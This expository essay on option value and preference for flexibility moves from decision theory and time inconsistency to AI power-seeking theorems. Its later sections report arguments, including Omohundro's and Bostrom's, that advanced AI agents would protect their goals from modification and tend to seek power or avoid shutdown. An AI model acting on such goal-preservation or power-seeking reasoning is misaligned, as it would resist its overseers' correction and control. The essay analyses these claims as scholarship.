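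They prove that Ann has more preference for flexibility than Ben if and only if the distribution of her later beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of his. For example, suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and Ann expects a signal that is right 90% of the time while Ben expects one that is right 60% of the time. After the signal, Ann's probability for the first state will be 0.9 or 0.1, and Ben's will be 0.6 or 0.4, so the distribution of her beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of his.

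The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

1. Blackwell showed that one distribution of later beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of another exactly when every menu is worth at least as much under it. Every menu is therefore worth at least as much to Ann as to Ben.
2. A commitment's worth depends only on a person's average later belief. Ann and Ben have the same average, so they value every commitment equally.
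3. If Ben prefers a menu to a commitment, Ann must therefore prefer it too.
4. Conversely, suppose Ann's beliefs were not a mean-preserving spread of Ben's. Some menu would then be worth more to Ben than to Ann. Given a commitment with a value between those two figures, Ben would keep the menu and Ann would commit, so Ann wouldn't have more preference for flexibility.

Dillenberger and colleagues suggest using this kind of comparison to investigate insider trading. A company can pay an employee in shares the employee must hold until a public announcement, or in shares the employee can sell earlier at the market price. Someone who expects no news before the announcement should value the two equally, but an employee who expects private information should value the second kind more. In practice, the possibility of unexpected public news also makes the right to sell early worth something, so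 investigators would have to compare the employee's valuation with the market's.

The definition can't rank people who start with different beliefs, because they also disagree about commitments. In the 2013 version of *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, Dillenberger and colleagues avoid this problem with a narrower test. They ask which bets a person likes less than a sure payoff but still values having as an option alongside it. Suppose Ann and Ben consider the same states possible, and each will learn which group of states contains the true one. Then Ann values every such bet that Ben values exactly when her groups are at least as fine as his. The test does add an option, but only to a menu with a single item.

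Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, prove a similar theorem for tastes. Their decision maker chooses consumption over an unlimited number of periods and is unsure how much utility future consumption will bring. They show that a greater preference for flexibility corresponds to a dilation of beliefs about those utilities. A dilation replaces each possible list of utilities with a lottery over lists whose average is the original list, so it is a mean-preserving spread in several dimensions.

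The diner's wider moods are a dilation of her original ones. We can replace (10, 4) with a 75% chance of (14, 3) and a 25% chance of (−2, 7) without changing the average, and we can do the same for (2, 6) with a 25% chance of (14, 3) and a 75% chance of (−2, 7).

In Sadowski and Krishna's setting, choices over long-run consumption uniquely determine the decision maker's beliefs about tastes, which menu choices in Kreps's setting do not. In the 2010 version, Krishna and Sadowski also connect uncertain tastes to market volatility. Their example is a "Lucas tree" economy, in which a representative consumer owns an asset that produces consumption goods. In this economy, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to a wider spread in the asset's price.

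### Why an extra option can lose value

Suppose items x and y are worth t and −t or the reverse, with equal chance, and item z is always worth 1. An agent that learns the values before choosing gets t from the menu of x and y. With z added it gets max(t, 1), so z adds

max(t, 1) − t = max(1 − t, 0).

This falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger t. Item z is a fallback for when neither x nor y is worth much. The further apart x and y are, the more the better one is worth and the less the agent needs z.

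The value of a menu is a convex function of its items' utilities. The value an extra option adds is the difference between two such functions, which need not be convex. Suppose z is worth 1 and is added to a menu of x and y. If x and y are worth 2 and −2, or −2 and 2, z adds nothing because one of them is already better. Halfway between these cases, x and y are both worth 0, so z adds 1. A convex function that is 0 in both cases could be at most 0 halfway between them.

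This problem doesn't arise when the smaller menu is a commitment to a single item. That item's expected utility depends only on its average utility, so its graph is a straight line, and subtracting a straight line from a convex function leaves a convex function.

More uncertainty makes the fallback more valuable if x and y move together instead of in opposite directions. For example, there might be an equal chance that both are worth t or both are worth −t.

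| t | What z adds if x and y move in opposite directions | What z adds if x and y move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

When x and y move together, they can both be bad at once, so the agent still needs z.

Ann and Ben disagree about extra options for the same reason. In an example from Dillenberger and colleagues, bet f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, bet g pays the reverse, and bet h pays 0.75 in both. The table shows these bets under Ann's 90% signal and Ben's 60% signal.

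| Starting menu | What is added | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | f and g | 0.15 | 0 |
| g and h | f | 0.075 | 0 |
| f and g | h | 0 | 0.15 |

Ann has a stronger preference for flexibility than Ben, but adding h to the menu of f and g is worth nothing to her. Her signal will always leave her 90% sure of one state, so she expects more from choosing between f and g than the 0.75 that h guarantees. Ben will be only 60% sure, so he would choose h.

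This kind of disagreement is unavoidable when two people, Ann and Ben, expect to learn differently. Dillenberger and colleagues point out that neither can then value every addition to every menu at least as much as the other does. Ann must consider some later belief more likely than Ben does. One can construct a menu that pays slightly less under that belief than under any other, and adding a bet that makes up the shortfall is worth more to Ann. Since probabilities add up to 1, Ben must consider some other belief more likely than Ann does, so the same construction with that belief gives an addition that is worth more to Ben.

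### Extra options that do gain value

More uncertainty about an extra item's value never makes the item less worth adding, as long as the added noise averages zero whatever the other items are worth. With the diner's original moods, chicken adds 0.5 if it is always worth 7. If it is worth 12 or 2 with equal chance, independently of her mood, it adds 2. But uncertainty can make the item less worth adding if the noise's average depends on what the other items are worth. If chicken is worth 9 in a fish mood and 5 in a lamb mood, its average is still 7, but it adds nothing because it is always slightly worse than the dish she would otherwise choose.

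Each extra item also gains value if all the items have the same average utility and the uncertainty about each grows by the same factor. Each item's utility is then m + ke, where m is the common average, e is the item's random deviation, and k sets the size of all the deviations. On average, the best item is worth m plus k times the average of the largest deviation, so doubling k doubles the value of adding any given items to a menu.

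The next table shows what a third item adds when all three utilities are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of each utility | What the third item adds if all averages are equal | What it adds if its average is 10 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 7.65 |
| 20 | 5.64 | 9.71 |
| 40 | 11.28 | 14.98 |

If the third item has a higher average than the other two, more uncertainty at first lowers the value it adds, because the others become more likely to beat it. As uncertainty keeps increasing, the third item's own good outcomes matter more, and the value it adds starts to rise. Someone who has tested only similar options might therefore wrongly conclude that more uncertainty always makes an extra option more valuable.

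### Whether expecting more information favours flexible positions

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They consider this relation important for decisions to hold liquid assets or delay irreversible investments, and use it in a simple model of the demand for money.

A small example shows why holding cash doesn't always become more attractive as uncertainty grows. Tomorrow an investor will choose between assets A and B, after learning B's lead over A, d. An investor with cash can buy either at no extra cost, while one who already holds A must pay 10 to switch to B. Holding cash is therefore better by

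max(d, 0) − max(d − 10, 0),

which is the payoff of a call with a strike of 0 minus that of a call with a strike of 10. If d is certain to be 0, cash has no advantage, and if d is equally likely to be −20 or 20, its advantage is 5. But if d is certain to be 10, the advantage is 10, and a spread of 20 in either direction reduces it to 5. The investor with cash gains from the wider spread, but the investor who holds A gains more.

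Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general condition for an agent that chooses a quantity, such as how much to save, then receives information and makes a second decision. The quantity's marginal value is the rate at which the agent's later expected utility rises with it, given what the agent has learned. If this marginal value is convex in the agent's later beliefs, expecting more information never lowers the quantity the agent chooses. If it is concave, expecting more information never raises the quantity. If it is neither, the direction of the effect depends on the particular information.

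When the first decision is whether to take an irreversible action, expecting more information never weakens the case for keeping options open. An agent that would decline the action when expecting little information would also decline it when expecting more, because the information can't help once the agent has committed.

Epstein then considers a planner who can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The planner will pave the last acre later if that looks better, so leaving it unpaved now is worth the larger of zero and the expected benefit of keeping it as a farm. That value is convex in the planner's beliefs, like the payoff of a call option, so a planner who expects more information paves less now. The information affects the first decision only if some possible findings would make the planner pave more later and others wouldn't.

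The same mathematics applies to a firm that can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later. The firm can't cancel an order, so it orders fewer machines now if it expects to learn more about future prices.

More information always raises the value of an extra option if that option only ever replaces one particular item, and does so whenever it is better than that item. The option then adds max(its value minus that item's value, 0), which is the payoff of a call option. An extra acre of farmland meets this condition because it only ever replaces having one acre less. Bet f also meets it when Ann adds f to g and h, because f replaces only h, but bet h doesn't when she adds h to f and g, because h replaces f under some beliefs and g under others.

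Savings don't always meet this condition. In another of Epstein's models, a person divides their wealth among consumption in three periods and may learn something about the return on second-period savings before choosing how much to save in that period. Saving more in the first period leaves more consumption plans to choose from later. But more information also improves the prospects of someone who has saved little, so the person may spend more in the first period.

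Epstein proves that the direction of the effect depends on relative risk aversion. The table shows a case with no interest on first-period savings and no discounting. Second-period savings either quadruple or fall to a quarter, with equal probability.

| Relative risk aversion | Share of wealth saved in the first period if the return stays unknown | Share saved if the person will learn the return before the second decision |
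|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, information makes both large and small savings more valuable, but it adds more value to small savings. The person therefore gives up some later flexibility to consume more now.

A firm that orders machinery before hiring workers may also order either more or less of it when the firm expects better information about its product's price. For a common class of production functions, the firm orders less if workers can easily replace machines and more if they can't.

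Epstein also compares the effects of better information and greater initial uncertainty. If the firm will know the price before it hires workers, greater uncertainty about the price changes its order for machinery in the same direction as better information would. For a saver who will learn nothing before the second decision, greater uncertainty about the return has the opposite effect from better information. An agent's initial uncertainty and the amount it expects to learn therefore need separate measures.

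### Which positions the volatility rule can rank

The volatility rule applies to any comparison between a menu of options and a commitment to a single option. If average utilities stay the same and the uncertainty resolves before the agent chooses, more uncertainty never reduces what the agent would give up to keep the menu. The rule also covers the choice between staying alive and dying if death leaves the agent with only one option, as it does in Tarsney's ranking of positions by power.

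The rule can't generally rank two positions that each leave several options open, even if one menu contains the other. For example, an agent might start with only x and be able to add first y and then z, with x and y moving in opposite directions as before. Adding y is worth t, and then adding z is worth max(1 − t, 0). If t rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of adding y rises with it and the value of adding z falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the total stays at 1. Greater uncertainty can therefore give an agent with very little power a stronger reason to seek more, while weakening that reason for an agent that already has several good options.

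## When goals change instead of becoming known

The volatility rule assumes that whoever chooses from the menu later will pick what the present agent would count as best. The diner who finds on Friday that she wants lamb will order it, and on Monday she already counted lamb as a good result if she turned out to want it. But an agent whose goals change leaves the choice to a later self with different goals.

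A diner loves lamb, but her new housemates may turn her vegetarian by Friday. She thinks this is as likely as not. If she still loves lamb on Friday, lamb will be worth 10 to her and mushroom risotto 4. If she has become vegetarian, lamb will be worth 0 and risotto 8. The value of keeping both dishes available until Friday depends on which taste she uses to judge that dinner.

| Monday's decision | Worth if Friday's taste counts | Worth if Monday's taste counts |
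|---|---|---|
| Order lamb now | 5 | 10 |
| Order risotto now | 6 | 4 |
| Book a table, choose on Friday | 9 | 7 |
| Option value | 3 | −3 |

Both columns have the same probabilities and the same meal for each kind of evening. She gains 3 by waiting if she thinks of Friday's taste as a discovery of what is good for her, but loses 3 if she thinks of it as a change in her goal.

Her advance order shows which view she takes. If she expects to discover her taste, she already averages over the possibilities and orders risotto, but if she fears her taste will change, she orders lamb. Skyrms's test for genuine learning is that a present belief is the average of the possible later ones, and it applies here to utilities as well.

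### Why Jensen's inequality no longer helps

Kreps's formula uses each possible later taste to judge the item that taste would choose. Under goal change, the present taste judges it instead, and a menu A is worth

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × u(c(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of the later taste s, u is the agent's present utility function and c(s) is the item in A that s ranks highest. Jensen's inequality no longer applies, because the formula has no maximum of u in it, only the present utility of somebody else's favourite.

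If the agent is unsure only about its later goals, the option value is never above zero, because no item on the menu can be worth more to the present agent than its own favourite. For the diner, the option value is −6r, where r is the probability that she becomes a vegetarian. Her uncertainty is greatest when r is one half, but the loss keeps growing until r is one. The strength of her later taste doesn't affect the loss either, because a vegetarian who finds lamb revolting orders the same risotto as one who mildly dislikes it.

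### The break-even case

Keeping options open can still be worthwhile if the agent also expects to learn something about the world. Suppose outcome P is worth −1 with probability q and 1 otherwise, and the agent will learn which before choosing. Outcome Q is always worth 0. Let q be at most one half, so that committing to P in advance is at least as good as committing to Q.

1. Committing to P is worth (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q.
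2. With stable goals, keeping both is worth 1 − q, because the agent takes P when it is good and Q when it isn't.
3. Now suppose that, with probability p, the later self has exactly opposed goals, whether or not P turns out well. It takes Q when P is worth 1 and takes P when P is worth −1, which is worth −q on average to the present agent.
4. Keeping both is then worth (1 − p)(1 − q) − pq, which simplifies to 1 − q − p.

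The option value is (1 − q − p) − (1 − 2q) = q − p. Flexibility therefore has positive value only when p is less than q, meaning the later self is less likely to have goals opposed to the agent's than P is to turn out badly. If q is 20%, the option value is 0.1 when p is 10% and −0.1 when p is 30%.

The worst case is when the changed self's goals are exactly opposed to the present ones. If they are instead unrelated, so that the changed self picks P half the time whatever P is worth, the option value is q − p/2, and flexibility is better as long as p is below 2q.

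The case also shows what happens to the volatility rule itself. Let x be P's worth, with Q still at 0. A later self with the same goals brings in max(x, 0), the payoff of a call. An opposed one brings in min(x, 0), which is concave, because it accepts every loss and declines every gain. The mixture of the two is

(1 − p) × max(x, 0) + p × min(x, 0).

The value of keeping both options has a slope of p when x is below zero and 1 − p when x is above zero, so it is convex in x only if p is at most one half. In that case, a mean-preserving spread in x can't lower the value. If p is greater than one half, such a spread can't raise the value, and it lowers it if the spread reaches both sides of zero.

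Even when p is below one half, the spread may not add enough value to make keeping both outcomes better than committing to P. Suppose q is 20% and p is 25%. P is worth 0.6 on average, and if it were certain to be worth 0.6, keeping both outcomes would be 0.15 worse than committing. The agent's uncertainty about the world, which leaves P worth either 1 or −1, reduces that disadvantage to 0.05.

### Binding a later self

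Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for example by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. The classic treatment is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* where Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

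In Strotz's model, a person discounts future satisfactions according to how far away they are. Suppose someone gives full weight to satisfaction now and half weight to satisfaction at any later date. Offered 10 in one year or 15 in two, they value these at 5 and 7.5 and plan to wait for the 15. A year later, the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 still counts for 7.5, so they take the 10. Today, then, the open choice is worth 5 to them and a binding commitment to wait is worth 7.5. The option value is −2.5, although nothing in the example is uncertain. Strotz proved that, with this kind of discounting, people are sure to follow their plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

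People who foresee the problem can "precommit" by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz's examples include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which pay poor returns. He had his own nine-month salary paid over twelve months, giving up interest he could have used. If people can't precommit, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

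Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't commit themselves in advance more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people willing to pay for options. Dean and McNeill suggest the same explanation for the limited demand for commitment devices today. On this account, a person can have reasons both to keep a choice open and to commit in advance.

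### Preferring a smaller menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study this through choices among menus, as Kreps had done for flexibility. In their example, someone who isn't yet hungry prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows she will crave the hamburger by noon. She may therefore prefer a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish.

They consider two ways she might value the larger menu. In one, the craving is irresistible. She will choose whatever maximises a temptation utility v, and she values the menu by the commitment utility u of that choice. This is the goal-change formula with a single later taste, and it gives the same behaviour as Strotz's consistent planner. In the other, she can resist at a cost, and the menu is worth

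max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is over all the items on the menu.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a commitment utility of 10 and the hamburger 4, and the vegetarian dish has no temptation value. If the hamburger's temptation value is 3, she resists it, but the effort reduces the menu's value from 10 to 7. If its temptation value is 8, she gives in and the menu is worth 4. Adding the hamburger makes her worse off even when she doesn't eat it.

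Gul and Pesendorfer's central condition is that a combination of two menus is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. This excludes Kreps's diner, who prefers a menu with both fish and lamb to a menu with only one of them. It also excludes some kinds of temptation. They acknowledge that temptations might add up, making the combined menu worse than either part, or might strike at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition rules out plausible forms of temptation that may matter in applications, and they propose weaker conditions.

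### How much freedom to leave

Most people who expect to be tempted also expect to learn something useful, so they should probably keep more than one option but not all of them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out which options such a person should keep.

In their model, someone divides money between spending c now and saving k for later. Just before deciding, they privately learn how much they need the money now, which is measured by θ and averages 1. The earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending and saving. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β between 0 and 1. Both selves agree that a greater need justifies more spending, so learning θ is a discovery. But when β is below 1, they disagree about how much weight to give savings, so this is a goal change.

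A later self with need θ behaves exactly as the earlier self would want someone with need θ/β to behave. Suppose β is 0.8 and needs range from 0.5 to 1.5. A later self with a need of 1 spends as if its need were 1.25. One with a need of 1.4 spends as if its need were 1.75, which the earlier self knows is impossible because it is above the range. Amador and colleagues say that only later selves whose behaviour matches some possible need "can make a case for their preferences".

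They prove that, when needs have an upper limit, everyone whose need is above some cut-off makes the same choice under the best set of options. For many distributions of needs, the best set is just a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more. The cut-off is the need θ* for which θ*/β equals the average of all needs at or above θ*. The minimum is what the earlier self would choose knowing only that the need was at least θ*. In the example, the cut-off is 1, since the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5 is 1.25.

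The table applies this condition to evenly distributed needs. It shows how often the best rule leaves the later self free to choose.

| Later self's weight on savings (β) | Needs from 0.8 to 1.2 | Needs from 0.5 to 1.5 | Needs from 0.2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 14% | 36% |

Each step to the right is a mean-preserving spread of needs, which increases the freedom the earlier self should leave wherever the selves disagree. Each step down makes the goal change larger and reduces that freedom. With β at 0.8 and the narrowest range of needs, the earlier self should leave no choice. The volatility rule therefore has a counterpart here, but it applies to uncertainty about needs, which both selves treat as relevant, and not to the disagreement between them.

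Amador and colleagues point out that people can impose such a minimum on themselves by putting part of their wealth into an asset they can't sell early. The same analysis applies when one party restricts another's choices, such as citizens capping the spending of a government that likes spending more than they do.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Writers on artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to the goals themselves. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems that act like rational economic agents will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess, which would resist being changed to value checkers too because it would then play less chess. Tarsney gives the example of a machine that maximises paperclips. If its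 goal changed to minimising them, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so by default it will want to prevent the change.

Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, as part of his case that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. One of these means is preserving their goals, which he calls "goal-content integrity". An article published by IEET, a technology think tank, compares this to the incentives and constraints that smokers use to make sure their future selves stick with quitting. It adds that artificial agents are unlikely to suffer from weakness of will as people do, so preserving the goal would be enough for them.

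The argument allows exceptions when the changed successor is worth more, by the agent's present goals, than the alternative. Self-Aware Systems gives the examples of a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and of defeated military systems that accept changes that preserve some of their goals rather than be destroyed.

When an agent grows less sure of its later goals, goal preservation and the volatility parallel predict opposite behavior. In the break-even case with q at 20%, suppose the chance of opposed goals rises from 10% to 40%. If goal uncertainty acted like volatility, the agent would now give up more to keep both outcomes available. An agent that judges by its present goals would instead stop preserving flexibility and commit to P, because the option value has fallen from 0.1 to −0.2.

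The conflict disappears if the agent can secure its goals first. It would then keep both outcomes open, which is worth 1 − q. Without secure goals, it gets the larger of 1 − 2q and 1 − q − p, so securing them is worth the smaller of p and q. Such an agent would want to fix its goals and stay flexible about how to achieve them. If it can't fix its goals, it has a reason to restrict its own later power.

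### Deferring to later goals

Some agents should not judge their later goals by their present ones. Someone who expects to outgrow a prejudice may regard the change as learning, even though it will reverse some of their preferences. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, develop a theory of changing tastes in which the range of tastes an agent might end up with never widens over time. These agents can value flexibility much as Kreps described, and can avoid manipulation only if they put a premium on flexibility. As the range narrows, they seem to be finding out what they want, even though the theory describes their tastes as changing.

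A different reason to defer is that a later self's satisfaction may matter in its own right. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and, as a socialist, plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he later asks, and tells her to regard the loss of his ideals as the end of him. The nobleman gives his later self's wishes no weight. His wife may find this harder in middle age, when the husband she lives with asks her to revoke the document.

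Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The break-even case shows what such weights do. Let w be the weight on the later self's utilities and 1 − w the weight on the present self's, and let p and q both be at most one half. Keeping both outcomes gives a different result from committing to P in only two situations:

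- The later self shares the present goals and P is bad, which has a probability of (1 − p)q. It takes Q, and both selves gain 1.
- The later self has opposed goals and P is good by present standards, which has a probability of p(1 − q). It takes Q, so the present self loses 1 and the later self gains 1, for a weighted gain of 2w − 1.

The option value is therefore

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)(2w − 1).

When w is 0, this is q − p, as before. When w is 1, it is q + p(1 − 2q), the same as for an agent that treats the later goals as a discovery. The table gives the option value when q is 20%.

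| Chance of opposed goals | Only present goals count (w = 0) | Both count equally (w = ½) | Only later goals count (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 30% | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

An agent that weights both selves equally always gains by keeping its options open, but it gains less as its later goals become less certain. Doubt about later goals raises the option value, as volatility would, only if w exceeds 1/(2(1 − q)), which is 0.625 here.

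Choosing the weights requires a common scale for the two selves' utilities, because doubling all of the later self's utilities has the same effect on the choice as doubling its weight relative to the present self's. Strotz saw a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and thought that comparing their utilities was as hard as comparing those of different people.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, try to avoid comparing the welfare of present and later selves. They consider a consumer who picks an asset they can't cash in early, because they would spend the money if they could. On Strotz's reading, this helps the present self at the expense of a later self who would have enjoyed spending it. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, the consumer's preferences never change, and early access to the money is a temptation too hard to resist. The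 consumer is then better off in every period without access. Both readings fit all the consumer's choices, so the choices alone can't show whether a later self has lost anything.

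## Uncertainty about what an AI system wants

Nobody knows what future AI systems will want, so researchers who study whether these systems will seek power often give an imaginary agent a random goal and work out what it would do. Their formulas resemble Kreps's formula for a diner with uncertain tastes, but in most of this work only the researcher is uncertain about the goal, because the agent knows what it wants.

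### How Turner and colleagues measure power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a numerical reward that the agent collects whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

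Their measure, POWER, takes four steps to calculate for a state s.

1. Take one reward function R, and find V(s), the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting at s can collect.
2. Subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts.
3. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns the total into an average per step. Without this, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.
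4. Average the result over a probability distribution of reward functions.

In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

An agent in a dead end collects the same reward R forever. After the first step, the total is γR/(1 − γ), which the third step turns back into R. If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end's POWER is 1/2.

Now suppose the agent can either stay at s or move to a second state and stay there. It settles in whichever state has the higher reward, so the POWER of s is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. With n such states to choose from, the POWER is n/(n + 1).

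Choices have to last to give the agent their full benefit. Turner and colleagues also consider a state from which the agent can visit a neighbouring state but must come straight back. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.58 for a very patient agent (γ close to 1).

Steps that a patient agent can undo hardly affect POWER. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Larger differences come from steps that the agent can't quickly reverse, such as letting someone shut it down.

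### Why a wider spread of rewards doesn't move the agent

POWER rises with the spread of the rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 1/2 − h and 1/2 + h, the dead end still has a POWER of 1/2, while the state with two lasting choices has a POWER of 1/2 + h/3. Like the diner's option value, the extra h/3 is the average of a maximum minus the value of the best commitment.

Suppose an agent can go left to a dead end or right to a state with two lasting choices. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it goes right if the best of the three final states is on the right.

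| Range of the rewards | POWER of the dead end | POWER of the state with two choices | Share of patient agents that go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 2/3 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 2/3 |

The share stays at 2/3 because each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, however wide the range is. Narrowing the range from 0–1 to 0.4–0.6 replaces every reward R with 0.4 + 0.2R. Every plan's discounted total V then becomes 0.4/(1 − γ) + 0.2V, so the plans stay in the same order and each agent acts as it did before.

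If the penalty for going right stays fixed while the agents' rewards spread over a wider range, more agents will accept it. They do so because they care more about the final states relative to the penalty, not because any of them has become less sure what it wants. But the penalty is itself a loss of reward, and if it grows with the other rewards, the agents' choices don't change.

The diner averages over tastes she might turn out to have, while POWER averages over different agents, each of which knows its own reward function. POWER describes how well an observer expects an agent with unknown goals to do from a given state.

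Turner and colleagues say that their results on power-seeking "do not hinge on such uncertainty" and also apply when the observer knows which reward function the agent will optimise. This is because their claims about "most" reward functions rest on counting. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the claims are about what is true for most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

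Suppose one of the three final states at the fork has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the reward is in the dead end on the left, the agent goes left, and an observer who knows where the reward is can predict this with certainty. Two of the three possible locations are on the right, so most rearrangements of this goal favour the side with more choices. This is true even if no one is uncertain about the goal.

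Knowing the goal changes the POWER scores. For an observer who is certain that the agent gets a reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER.

### Tarsney's random agents

Discounted rewards collected at every step are a special kind of goal. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes, and his agents are certain that their utilities will not change. He calls an agent random if its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions: it treats all outcomes alike, it rules out no utility function, and it gives complete indifference zero probability.

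He then defines four ways one position can give an agent more power than another. The simplest is inclusion, under which death ranks near the bottom. The table shows what he proves about a random agent choosing between position A and a less powerful position B.

| Relation | What A offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
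| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A, but may choose B |

More money, energy or computing power might give an agent the second kind of advantage, if they help with every goal. In the relabelled versions, the positions being compared lead to different outcomes, and the extra power may be useless. In Tarsney's example, B is a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. A offers two lotteries. One swaps B's chances of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other makes outcome 2 even more likely. Any agent that prefers outcome 1 takes B and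 any agent that prefers outcome 2 takes A, so a random agent is equally likely to take A or B.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, which the table shows for four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

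| Agent | Worth of striking one outcome out | Worth of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An observer who doesn't know which outcome is the odd one out is equally unsure about both agents. Any given outcome is worth 1 with probability 3/4 for the first agent and 1/4 for the second, so the variance is 3/16 in both cases. Yet the two agents always make opposite choices. We therefore can't use the amount of the observer's uncertainty to predict which position an agent will prefer. We would need to know something about the shape of the agent's utility function.

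The gaps in the ranking matter less if an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute power, which is at least as good as any other position for every utility function. Tarsney thinks his results predict little about AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more has serious drawbacks.

### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

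Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, objects that power can be useful to an agent but not worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He adds that defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends that requires no sacrifice makes its usefulness trivial, since birthday candles that required no sacrifice would be useful in the same sense.

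Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but imply that every agent with any preferences would accept some small loss or risk to reach a position that is better by the interiority relation. Staying alive also counts as a gain in power under his definitions, always by inclusion and typically by the stronger relation of interiority.

Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. He finds that in any one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If there are three or more acts and the draws follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

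This bias does come from a difference in spread. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many different outcomes averages over all of them, so the act is rarely the best or the worst available. An act with a nearly certain outcome has a more extreme expected utility and is therefore more likely to be the best. But only the acts' relative spreads matter, so if the observer became twice as unsure of the worth of every outcome, the chances would still be 38%, 33% and 29%.

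An agent can leave less to chance without gaining power. Gallow points out that Sia, a hypothetical AI, may not know what she will choose after improving her own thinking, and that if she is a disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

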